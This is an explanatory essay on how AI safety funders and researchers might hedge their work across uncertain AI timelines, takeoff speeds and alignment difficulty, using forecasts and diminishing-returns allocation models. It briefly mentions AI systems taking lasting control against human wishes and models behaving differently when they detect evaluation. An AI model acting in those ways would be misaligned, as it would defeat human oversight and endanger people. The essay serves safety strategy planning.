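# Hedging AI safety work across timelines, takeoff speeds and alignment difficulty

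## Three uncertainties that decide which AI safety work pays off

AI safety work is what researchers, officials, funders and campaigners do to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Some of it is technical research on making AI systems safe. Most of the rest is governance work on the laws, institutions, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Both are largely preparation for a time when AI becomes capable enough to change civilisation. Nobody knows when that time will come, how quickly events will then move, or how hard the technical problems will be.

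Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects. A small team wants two months to build a test of whether a current AI model behaves differently when there are signs that it is being evaluated. A group of academics wants ten years to found a research field on how goals form inside AI systems. If AI transforms the world in 2028, companies will have had the test for more than a year, but the field's first doctoral students will still be writing their theses. If the change comes in 2045, companies will have long since retired the models the test was built for, and the field may be supplying the methods everyone relies on. Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty matter too. Learning that a model fails the test does little good if the company has only days to react, and a theory of goals is wasted effort if ordinary training already produces well-behaved systems.

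The funder faces three cruxes, which are uncertain questions whose answers would change which strategy is best. They concern timelines (when powerful AI arrives), takeoff speed (how fast it then improves) and alignment difficulty (how much it takes to make a very capable AI reliably do what its developers intend). A world is one combination of answers, such as early arrival, fast takeoff and hard alignment. Even with only two possible answers to each question, there are eight worlds.

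### When transformative AI arrives

A timeline is properly a probability distribution over arrival dates, though people often quote a single year. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord sets the threshold at transformative AI, which he defines as AI that brings civilisational change. His examples are systems that could take over from humanity if misaligned, that have made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that have doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold to serve as a deadline, because plans that produce results later are likely to be heavily disrupted.

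Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of his distribution, runs from 3 to 100 years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading proponent of short timelines, also had a very wide distribution when Ord wrote. He was forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considered 2028 the most likely year but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, which gives 28% for the present term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. On that forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

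In a reply to Ord, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put a 25% chance on AI research and development being fully automated in less than two and a half years, and a 50% chance on less than five. That could happen while most of the economy still looks much as it does now. So the three men were forecasting different events, which explains some of the difference between their dates.

Larger panels give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May poll of the institute's panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The poll defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel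 would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, gave 2047.

It is hard to say how far to trust any of these numbers. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, looks at five kinds of expert and finds none of their forecasts especially reliable, though every group has moved its dates closer. Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scores forecasts against 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. The institute's own panel, for example, expected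 that by the end of 2026 the best model would manage, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert between three and four hours. A model passed three hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. This is a reason to move the panel's dates somewhat earlier, although a forecast that is too slow about the next year isn't necessarily too slow about 2050.

On 5 November, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had spent months inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026)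 took that central estimate as its starting point. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders have to take much of METR's assessment on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. They calculate that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume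 that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development.

The same group had already changed its dates in the spring, when Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). AI reaches that stage when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August the group shortened its timelines only slightly, and judged that reality was moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Forecasts like these will be revised many times during a ten-year grant.

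Others read the METR findings differently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the ablest humans, within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes, is possible within six to twelve months. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research, not the steps that come after it. People with long timelines tend to argue that those later steps depend on things such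 as gathering data in fields outside AI research, and faster research at Anthropic does not affect that argument.

Tadepalli's point seems right, and it helps in interpreting the spread of forecast dates. METR's evidence should move forecasts of automated AI research to much earlier dates. How far it should shift Ord's forecast of 2038, which he repeated in July, depends on how long it takes to get from automated research to transformation.

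### How fast, and how hard

That interval is close to what people in the field mean by takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that many people who worry little about catastrophe now expect AGI very soon but expect any transformation of the world to come very late. She adds that those who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to use the term for a less powerful kind of AI, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it is.

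Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She proposes measuring takeoff speed by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the classic fast view, AI that automates AI research sets off a feedback loop that produces vastly superhuman systems within months. Those systems then need only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. The slow view includes the same loop, but it can't close until machines also do the physical work behind AI, so the world takes some years to become unrecognisable. She suspects most sceptics expect no takeoff at all. They think AI will make research modestly faster, or just keep it from stagnating.

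Takeoff speed matters when choosing a project because it affects who has time to act. A legislature that needs a year or two to pass a statute can respond during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the only precautions may be those the leading company already has in place. Cotra also notes that if a six-month lead in AI put a country centuries ahead in weapons, that country could probably impose its will on everyone else.

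Alignment difficulty is harder to forecast than timelines or takeoff speeds, since the systems don't exist yet. Today's training methods might mostly solve the problems, or the problems might be ones that nobody could solve in the time available. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Mowshowitz has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. Both judgements depend on time as well as difficulty, because a problem that takes ten years to solve is almost impossible for people who have one year.

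### Which work helps in which world

A project pays off in a given world if doing it makes that world go better. It has to produce results before the deadline and deal with a problem that people in that world face and would not have solved anyway.

Ord illustrates the effect of a deadline with a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to real influence on readers. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five. If the book is worthless when it comes too late, it keeps 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. It is therefore still the best choice if, deadline aside, it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as a quick project that is sure to finish. Greenblatt gives even odds of automated AI research within five years, and taking that as the deadline raises the required ratio to 2. For someone 90% sure that the deadline will fall within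 five years, the ratio is 10. Projects can easily differ in value by a factor of two, so Ord and Greenblatt might still back the same book, but a required ratio of 10 would rule out most books.

The entries below give the rough conditions under which each of six common kinds of work helps most. Most of the work is still somewhat useful under other conditions.

| Kind of work | Arrival | Takeoff | Alignment |
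|---|---|---|---|
| Plans using existing techniques | Early | Fast or slow | Easy to moderate |
| Foundational research | Late | Fast or slow, if the results come first | Hard |
| National law | Late, or early if a bill is well advanced | Slow | Any, if companies would otherwise skimp on safety |
| Treaties | Late | Slow | Hard, where the main need is time |
| Student outreach | Late | Slow | Hard |
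| Work inside AI companies | Early | Fast | Easy to moderate |

Training time explains some of the arrival column, since a student who first hears of the subject this winter may need five years to become useful. The rest comes from how much the world changes in the meantime. Ord points out that by 2035 different companies may lead AI, perhaps after a bust, and that high unemployment could have made voters far more willing to regulate. A career spent gaining influence inside one of today's firms would then have lost much of its value, and a law that has no chance now might pass. Slow work can also add up to a great deal over time. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for them.

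The entry for treaties is the most open to dispute. Negotiations are slow, which suggests that treaties are more useful if advanced AI arrives late. Yet Lifland and colleagues conclude from their 2027 forecast that an industry-wide pause, and then an international agreement, is incredibly urgent. Their dates assume that development isn't deliberately slowed. A successful agreement would delay advanced AI, so this kind of governance work is partly an attempt to change the timeline as well as a bet on it.

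### One person's bets and the field's

A portfolio is how one actor, or the whole field, divides money and labour among kinds of safety work. Hedging means putting some of that money and labour into work suited to scenarios other than the one judged most important, so that some of the work is useful if that judgement is wrong. Mowshowitz asks for a kind of hedge within a single plan. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it relies entirely on 2027 and has no fallback.

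It is reasonable to ask a government to hedge, but strange to ask it of a doctoral student, who can't split their time between a laboratory and a ministry without doing both jobs badly. Ord would have people specialise, so that the field hedges even though hardly anyone in it does. Somebody should be working on each plausible timeframe. People who are well placed to do something useful this year should continue, and a person with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might come first.

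No one coordinates the field, so if each person sensibly picks the scenario that looks most important, and they have all read the same forecasts, together they make one large bet that no one chose. Ord suspects something like this has happened. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little about early arrival, while the people already working on AI risk may have moved from hedging against it to betting on it, though he admits that the full range of work is hard to see. Greenblatt accepts much of Ord's case for wide distributions over arrival dates but still thinks most people should focus on early arrival, mainly because he expects the same effort to do more good in that case.

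A funder can hedge more easily than a student because it can split its money among several kinds of work, while a career is usually hard to split. But money spent on building a research field over ten years can't also pay for two-month tests. If advanced AI arrives in 2028, a funder that supported both will have fewer test results and a half-built field. How much expected value does a funder give up by spreading its money instead of putting it all on the scenario that looks most important?

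## How to divide effort between possible worlds

How much a funder loses by spreading its money across scenarios depends mainly on how fast the returns to extra work fall. If the hundredth researcher preparing for the early arrival of advanced AI achieves as much as the first, the funder should put all its money into one scenario. If the hundredth achieves only a hundredth as much, even a funder that thinks late arrival is much more likely may do more good by paying for work on early arrival, as long as few other people are doing it.

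### The rule for logarithmic returns

For each world i, let pᵢ be its probability and sᵢ its stakes, meaning how much good it would do to solve the safety problem there. Other people will have put bᵢ units of effort into that world by its deadline, and the funder adds xᵢ. A unit could be a researcher-year or a million dollars. Suppose the value of the work rises with the natural logarithm (ln) of total effort, so that every doubling adds the same amount. The funder then divides its budget among the xᵢ so as to maximise

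Σ pᵢ sᵢ ln(bᵢ + xᵢ)

One more unit of effort in world i adds pᵢsᵢ/(bᵢ + xᵢ), the derivative of that world's term. If this value were higher in one funded world than in another, the funder could do better by moving a unit to the world where it is higher. At the best division, the value is therefore the same, λ, in every world the funder supports, so bᵢ + xᵢ = pᵢsᵢ/λ. Total effort in each of these worlds, including what others supply, should be proportional to probability times stakes. The funder should add nothing to a world where others already supply more than pᵢsᵢ/λ, because even the first unit there would add less than λ.

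Suppose a funder is dividing effort between two worlds with equal stakes. Early arrival has a probability of 30%, and others will supply 10 units of effort. Late arrival has a probability of 70%, and others will supply 100. The funder's first unit is worth 0.3/10 = 0.03 in the early world and 0.7/100 = 0.007 in the late one, so it does over four times as much good in the early world. This advantage shrinks as the funder adds effort there, and disappears when the early world's total reaches 0.3/0.007, or about 43 units. The funder should therefore put roughly its first 33 units into the early world and split anything beyond that 30/70. With 100 units, it would give 53 to the early world and 47 to the late one, for totals of 63 and 147. If success mattered twice as much in the early world, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.7, and the two totals should be nearly equal.

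A funder with only 20 units should put everything on early arrival rather than hedge, even though it thinks late arrival is more than twice as likely and the field as a whole should devote 70% of its effort to late arrival. Under this rule, hedging within a single budget makes sense only for a funder big enough to close the gap that others have left. Ord's advice that individuals specialise while the field hedges therefore applies to small funders too.

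Forecasting bᵢ is the hard part in practice, because it includes money that nobody has raised yet and other funders may change their plans when they see what this one does. Suppose two funders with 33 units each notice the same gap and don't know about each other. The early world then gets 76 units when 53 would have been best, and the pair does about 6% less good than it could have done together. Being unsure about bᵢ also raises the value of the first unit. If others will supply either 5 or 15 units to the early world, with even odds, that unit is worth a third more than if they will certainly supply 10, because the average of 1/5 and 1/15 is 0.133 rather than 0.1.

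The same rule works for any number of worlds, and there could be many. Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2017 slides on what portfolio of work to want, *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, also list uncertainties about how many major research groups there will be, whether industry, government or academia will develop AGI, and how far the AI in development will be ahead of the AI in use.

### Why the returns might be logarithmic

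Cotton-Barratt, a former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, bases his case for the logarithm on uncertainty about how difficult problems are. People can estimate the resources needed for some tasks, such as giving every child a laptop. For others, such as writing down a concrete description of human values, nobody knows the resources needed even to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt models such a problem as having a difficulty D, where putting in D resources solves it completely and putting in less achieves nothing. His rough test for deep uncertainty is that no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than a 30% chance of containing D.

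Suppose alignment might take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance that z researcher-years are enough is then ln(z/10)/ln(10,000). Each doubling of effort within that range adds about 7.5 percentage points, whether it takes the total from 50 to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000. Going from 100 researcher-years to 101 raises the chance of success by about 1 in 900, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 raises it by about 1 in 9,000. So although the solution is all-or-nothing, the expected returns to working on it are smooth, and the value of an extra researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total.

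Real beliefs about difficulty are never exactly flat on a logarithmic scale, and Cotton-Barratt offers the flat version as a crude approximation for the middle of the range. It fails if people know something about either end of that range. A problem might combine a mysterious part with a routine part known to take 1,000 units, so the first 1,000 units can't finish it. Or a slow, dependable method might take 100,000 units, and the only doubt is whether anyone will find a quicker one.

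Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar result for a whole research field with a different argument. He imagines many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, with no link between how hard a problem is and how much good solving it does. If researchers start with the easiest problems, or with those that offer the most benefit per unit of effort, each doubling of effort yields about the same benefit during the field's productive middle period. This means returns are roughly logarithmic. If researchers work on everything in parallel, returns diminish more slowly. In one of his examples, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last, the value of an extra unit of effort fell by a factor of 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He doubts that this exception matters much,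 since fields usually open up new questions as they grow. But he accepts that the logarithmic approximation can break down near a field's beginning or end, which could affect AI safety because parts of it are still near the beginning.

### When they are not

Other curves can give very different answers. Suppose value is proportional to total effort raised to a power a between 0 and 1. If nobody else is working on either world, equalising the value of the last unit gives each world a share proportional to (pᵢsᵢ)^(1/(1−a)). The closer a is to 1, the more slowly returns diminish, and the more of the budget goes to the world with the larger pᵢsᵢ. The entries below keep the 30/70 odds and equal stakes.

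| Returns to total effort | Early/late split if nobody else is working | Value of the first early unit relative to the first late one, if others supply 10 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper than logarithmic (a = −1) | 40/60 | 43 |
| Logarithmic | 30/70 | 4.3 |
| a = 0.5 | 16/84 | 1.4 |
| a = 0.625 | 9/91 | 1.0 |
| a = 0.9 | 0.02/99.98 | 0.5 |
| Linear (a = 1) | 0/100 | 0.4 |

The right-hand column makes it harder to give a firm answer, because the result depends heavily on the assumed returns. With logarithmic returns, the neglected early world has a fourfold advantage. With a = 0.625 it has almost none, and with a = 0.9 the first unit is worth nearly twice as much in the late world.

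The figure of 0.625 comes from philanthropy. The funder Open Philanthropy treated returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled the returns of GiveWell, which recommends charities, with an exponent equivalent to a = 0.625. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that returns follow a power of this kind if a funder takes the best opportunities first and the opportunities follow a power law, with a few excellent ways to spend money and a great many poor ones. Cotton-Barratt, replying to the essay, still leaned towards the logarithm for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs. He thought something like the power law might be right for funding research, because there could be any amount of mediocre research to pay for, especially once a funder is known to be willing to pay. If so, a researcher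 choosing a problem and a funder choosing grants should use different curves, and the funder's would favour the neglected world less.

Returns can also diminish faster than logarithmically. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers a subject where some lines of inquiry are far more promising than others, and people can tell fairly reliably which ones. They try the best ideas first, and after that their progress slowly approaches a ceiling. The curve in the row with a = −1, where value is minus one divided by effort, has such a ceiling. With this curve, the split is closer to even and neglect matters far more.

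If work in each world had linear returns, the funder should put all its money into the world where pᵢsᵢ times the benefit per unit is highest. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a huge pile of rubbish in a backyard, where each further payment removes about as much as the last. What others were doing would not matter until the pile was gone.

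Concentrating on one world also makes more sense when projects have a minimum useful size. Suppose that preparing for each world takes a project of at least 25 units, that a smaller project achieves nothing, and that nobody else will pay. A funder with 30 units can pay for one useful project, but if it splits the money evenly between worlds, it gets none. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* compares such projects to laying a railway or making a documentary, where a half-finished job is worthless and people know the total cost to within a factor of two or three.

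The same essay explains that this argument is weaker for the largest problems, because many people contribute to them and nobody knows where the threshold is. If others will supply 100 researcher-years to the earlier problem, which might take 10 to 100,000, someone certain that it takes 105 would think a grant for 10 more years decisive. On the uncertain view, the grant raises the chance of success by ln(1.1)/ln(10,000), or about one percentage point. That may still be worth paying for, but it doesn't require the funder to concentrate all their money. A threshold for a single project, such as the smallest team that can run a laboratory, is a better reason to concentrate than a threshold for solving alignment.

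The assumption of logarithmic returns is least believable when almost nobody is working on a problem. Taken literally, it implies that the first bit of effort on a scenario nobody has worked on is infinitely valuable. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* once assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisations working on it, so there was nowhere to give. The essay itself mentions teleportation, which nobody researches because nobody knows how to begin. An AI scenario could also be neglected because it is hard to make progress on. For example, little safety work may be aimed at the possibility that AI will transform the world in eight months, because few projects could finish in time.

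A different model captures part of this worry. In Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), each unit of effort raises the log-odds of success by a fixed amount α, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The gain in probability is then α × p × (1 − p), where p now stands for the chance of success. This gain is greatest when success and failure are equally likely, and tiny when either is nearly certain. If the chance of success is 10% in the early world and 50% in the late one, and a unit of effort shifts the log-odds equally in both, the gains are in the ratio 0.09 to 0.25. After weighting by the 30% and 70% probabilities of the early and late worlds, a unit does about six and a half times as much good in the late world. Under the logarithmic rule, it did four times as much good in the early one.

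Forethought warns that α varies enormously between problems, and a unit of effort probably shifts the odds further where few people are working. That would restore some of the early world's advantage. The logarithm still seems the best starting point for research on a problem of unknown difficulty, but it is a poor guide to work that needs a known minimum budget, or to a world for which nobody has a plan.

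### The 2015 estimates

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put numbers into a rule of this kind. He compared the problem of "AI soon", where people would first have to deal with roughly human-level artificial general intelligence within 20 years, with that of "AI later", where this would happen in 20 to 70 years. He left out longer timelines because he thought current work would matter less for them. By his account, nearly everyone at the time thought AI was much more likely to come later.

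His first model covers the direct value of work. A unit's value is the probability of facing the problem times the chance that the unit solves it, and with logarithmic returns that chance is inversely proportional to all the resources the problem will ever receive before its deadline. Cotton-Barratt added a correction for nearsightedness. Work done today is less relevant than work done when AI has nearly arrived, because people can't yet see what will be useful, and the handicap is probably worse for a distant deadline. The value of a unit on AI soon, relative to one on AI later, is then

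(probability ratio, soon to later) × (relevance ratio, soon to later) × (resource ratio, later to soon)

In his second model, work attracts more work, and the effort on each problem grows exponentially. Raising the total done so far by 1% therefore also raises every later total by 1%. With logarithmic returns, that lasting increase is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. The comparison then depends on the probability ratio and how much work each problem has already had, not on future resources.

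Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates. Eight of them estimated one probability ratio after a discussion. The other quantities each received five estimates, made without discussion.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total resources by the deadline, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
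| Work done so far, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the median estimates, the direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so a unit of effort on AI soon was worth about three times as much as a unit on AI later. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so a unit on AI later was worth about one and a half times as much as a unit on AI soon. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The growth model, for instance, favours AI later because it unrealistically assumes that exponential growth never ends.

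The individual estimates differ too much for the medians to settle the question. Changing only the resource ratio from its lowest estimate to its highest raises the direct-work result from 0.46 to 9.9. Using the lowest estimate for every quantity gives about 0.12, and using the highest gives about 150, although perhaps no single researcher held either set of views. The growth model's range is 0.17 to 17. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion.

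He also warned that the results depended quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If value rises with the square root of effort instead, the tenfold difference in resources counts for only a factor of 3.2, and the direct-work result falls from 3.3 to 1.04. With GiveWell's exponent it falls to 0.78, so AI later comes out ahead even on the model meant to favour AI soon.

His firmest conclusion still holds. Neither kind of work was several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one was often better than a typical opportunity in the other. He also concluded, less firmly, that the field should pay more attention to scenarios where AI arrives soon, and that people working on scenarios where it arrives later should mostly try to draw in others.

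Cotton-Barratt's case for working on the scenario where AI arrives soon was partly psychological. If someone gives early arrival a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, the true chance will probably look like zero in hindsight, and few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste. He thought this put people off more than a close, concrete threat drew them in. But he worried that a large, confident effort aimed at early arrival could look silly when the date passed, and make it harder to win attention for the more likely scenario, in which AI arrives late.

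### The probability ratio in 2026

The most outdated estimate is 0.22, the 2015 median for the ratio of the probability that AI arrives soon to the probability that it arrives later. Counting 20 years from now, "soon" means by 2046 and "later" means between 2046 and 2096. Linear interpolation between the quartiles of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel (2039, 2050 and 2065) puts about 41% of the panel's pre-2100 probability before 2046, for a ratio of roughly 0.7. Ord's distribution, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, has more than half its probability before 2046 and a tenth of it more than a century away, so his ratio is at least 1.25. A smooth curve through his figures gives about 2.6. Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term gives only a 24% chance to arrival after January 2037, so his ratio is above 3. The three forecasts concern different thresholds, but all three ratios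 are well above 0.22.

Some of the rise is due to the passage of time. With the original boundary of 2035, the panel's ratio would be perhaps a quarter, close to what the institute's researchers said in 2015.

With a ratio of 0.7 and the other medians unchanged, the direct-work model gives 10.5 and the growth model 2.1, so both now favour AI soon. But the other medians are old too. At the panel's odds, the growth model favours AI soon only if AI later has already received more than 1.4 times as much work as AI soon. That may have been true in 2015, but it may no longer be if, as Ord suspects, the field is now betting on early arrival.

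A 20-year boundary is also too coarse for most present decisions. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares the automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045, and all three dates would count as soon. Cotton-Barratt called his cut-off somewhat arbitrary and invited readers to move it. With a five-year cut-off, Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time gives a ratio of 0.25, almost exactly where the 2015 estimates began. Assuming logarithmic returns, equal stakes and equally relevant work, a unit of effort aimed at the next five years is then worth more than one aimed at later arrival only if other people will put more than four times as much effort into the later worlds as into the earlier ones. For someone who shares Greenblatt's even odds and treats automated AI research as the deadline, other people need only put more effort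 into the later worlds than into the earlier ones.

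## Whether to aim at early or late arrival

The amount of work other people will do is only one reason the same effort might achieve more in one scenario than in another. A researcher may also have a clearer idea of what to prepare for, more influence over the people building AI, or more time to become good at the job. The combined effect is usually called leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if a given scenario happens. The value of aiming at a scenario is its probability times its leverage. Someone who gives early arrival a one-in-five chance should still aim at it if leverage is more than four times as high there as under late arrival.

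As Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, points out, people have paid far more attention to the probabilities than to leverage.

### Reasons to favour early arrival

The most common argument for aiming at early arrival is that it will always get less work. If advanced AI comes soon, the people who worry about it today will have done most of the preparation, because governments, universities and other donors won't have had time to join in. Early arrival gets less work even if the workforce never grows, as an example from 2023 shows. A planner has 500 people, nobody else will work on the problem, and transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 or 20 years. If she divides her people equally between the two scenarios for the first decade, each gets 2,500 person-years of work. If AI still hasn't arrived, the later scenario gets another 5,000 in the second decade, for a total of 7,500.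 To give each scenario 5,000, she has to have everyone work on the earlier one for the whole first decade.

With logarithmic returns and equal stakes, the two scenarios should receive equal totals if they are equally likely. If the earlier scenario has a 30% chance and the later one 70%, the totals should be 3,000 for the earlier and 7,000 for the later, and the earlier scenario still gets 60% of the first decade's work. If the workforce doubles for the second decade, the earlier scenario ends up with half as much work as the later one even if it gets all the work of the first decade.

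All this assumes that, for the later scenario, a year of work in the second decade is as useful as a year in the first. That is roughly true of writing safety tests but false of founding a research field, which has to start long before the field is useful. The planner in the example also controls everyone's work, whereas a real person has to consider what the rest of the field is already doing. If Toby Ord is right that AI safety specialists may have gone from hedging against early arrival to betting on it, the gap may be smaller than the example suggests.

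Near-term AI is also easier to plan for. People preparing for 2028 can make a good guess at which companies will lead, what techniques they will use and who will be in government. Many AI safety researchers think most early work on alignment was of little use, largely because nobody knew what advanced systems would be like. Ord, in his essay for Forethought, accepts that the distant future is hard to predict. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models and no transformers, the type of neural network behind them. But he concludes that people should be less keen on work tailored to today's companies and politics. Uncertainty about the 2030s is a strong reason not to write a detailed safety plan for them now, but a much weaker objection to training able people, who can adapt.

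Early arrival may also be more dangerous, because people will have had less time to prepare and AI may improve faster once it arrives. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance of happening and carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, while late arrival has an 80% chance and carries a 5% risk. Early arrival then contributes 6 percentage points of risk and late arrival contributes 4, so 60% of the total risk comes from the less likely scenario. Delaney notes that people who think catastrophe is unlikely overall may have particular reason to focus on unusually early dates, because most of the remaining risk could lie there.

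But effort doesn't always help in a dangerous scenario. If a company will have transformative AI next year, few people outside its senior staff, the government and their advisers can do much about it. Extra danger can make effort more or less useful, depending partly on how hard alignment is, since effort does little good in a scenario that is already almost hopeless.

The last argument is that preparing for early arrival keeps more options open. Someone who prepares for 2028 can switch to preparing for 2040 if nothing happens, but someone who prepares for 2040 and is surprised in 2028 can't go back and prepare for the earlier date.

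That works only if the later projects can wait. Delaney gives community building as an example of work that nobody can rush at the end. Forecasts are also unlikely to settle in time for people to know when to switch. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes recording a video about why so many experts had longer timelines than a year earlier. By the time he published it, opinion was already swinging back. Someone who keeps putting off longer projects to prepare for the next two years may reach 2040 without having started any of them.

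### Reasons to favour late arrival

More time lets the field grow. In a January 2026 note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill put the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies much of AI safety's money and staff, at 10–25% a year. If that continued from 2027, the community's resources would be two to six times as large by 2035, and about 6 to 55 times as large by 2045. Taylor and MacAskill add that a movement can also fade, lose its money or drift from its original values.

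Growth gives a researcher or organisation more leverage under late arrival only if they grow faster than everybody else's effort. Suppose returns are logarithmic, and a researcher spends the next eight years recruiting and training five others. If total effort has also grown sixfold by then, the six of them together will achieve only about as much per year as the researcher would have achieved alone at the start. The case for waiting therefore applies only to those who can grow faster than the field, which many people who are just starting out can reasonably expect to do.

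The AI safety workforce is young, and a 23-year-old may have little influence in 2028 but could run a government department by 2045. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Todd suggested that investing in careers and organisations could give people roughly ten times more leverage in the 2030s, and that many should do so even though it might be too late. Someone who already runs a department has much less to gain from waiting.

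One of Ord's examples is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined, and he estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. His other examples are the field of AI governance and his book *The Precipice*, which he nearly didn't write because he thought AGI might be too close. All three succeeded, but the average return on founding an organisation must be much lower than these examples suggest, because it also includes organisations that closed after two years.

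Politics might also become more favourable. High unemployment could make voters want regulation, and Delaney notes that the present US administration may be unusually unlikely to listen to safety advocates. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord argues that the longer AI takes, the more likely national or international projects are to displace companies at the frontier. He thinks building a European or international alternative to the American companies would be pointless if only two years remain, but could be the most important project of all if there are ten.

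On the other hand, safety specialists could lose the influence they have. Many now work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them, and Taylor and MacAskill expect these specialists would find it harder to reach the people in charge of a government project. They would have even less influence if the leading projects were in China. Ord also worries that the public will stop listening to people who have spent years warning of a catastrophe that hasn't come.

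By 2035 or 2045, science and philosophy will also have had eight or eighteen more years to advance than by 2027. Researchers have only recently begun to analyse some of the threats in depth, such as AI-assisted coups, and may find much better ways to prevent them. But that depends on people doing the research, and some of it has to start now. If governments come to understand the dangers well, they will probably deal with more of them unaided, leaving less for any one extra person to do.

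### Ord and Greenblatt

Ord and Ryan Greenblatt disagreed less in March 2026 than it seemed. Ord had already granted in his essay that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. But he thought the field was probably undervaluing projects that take five years or more. He guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best.

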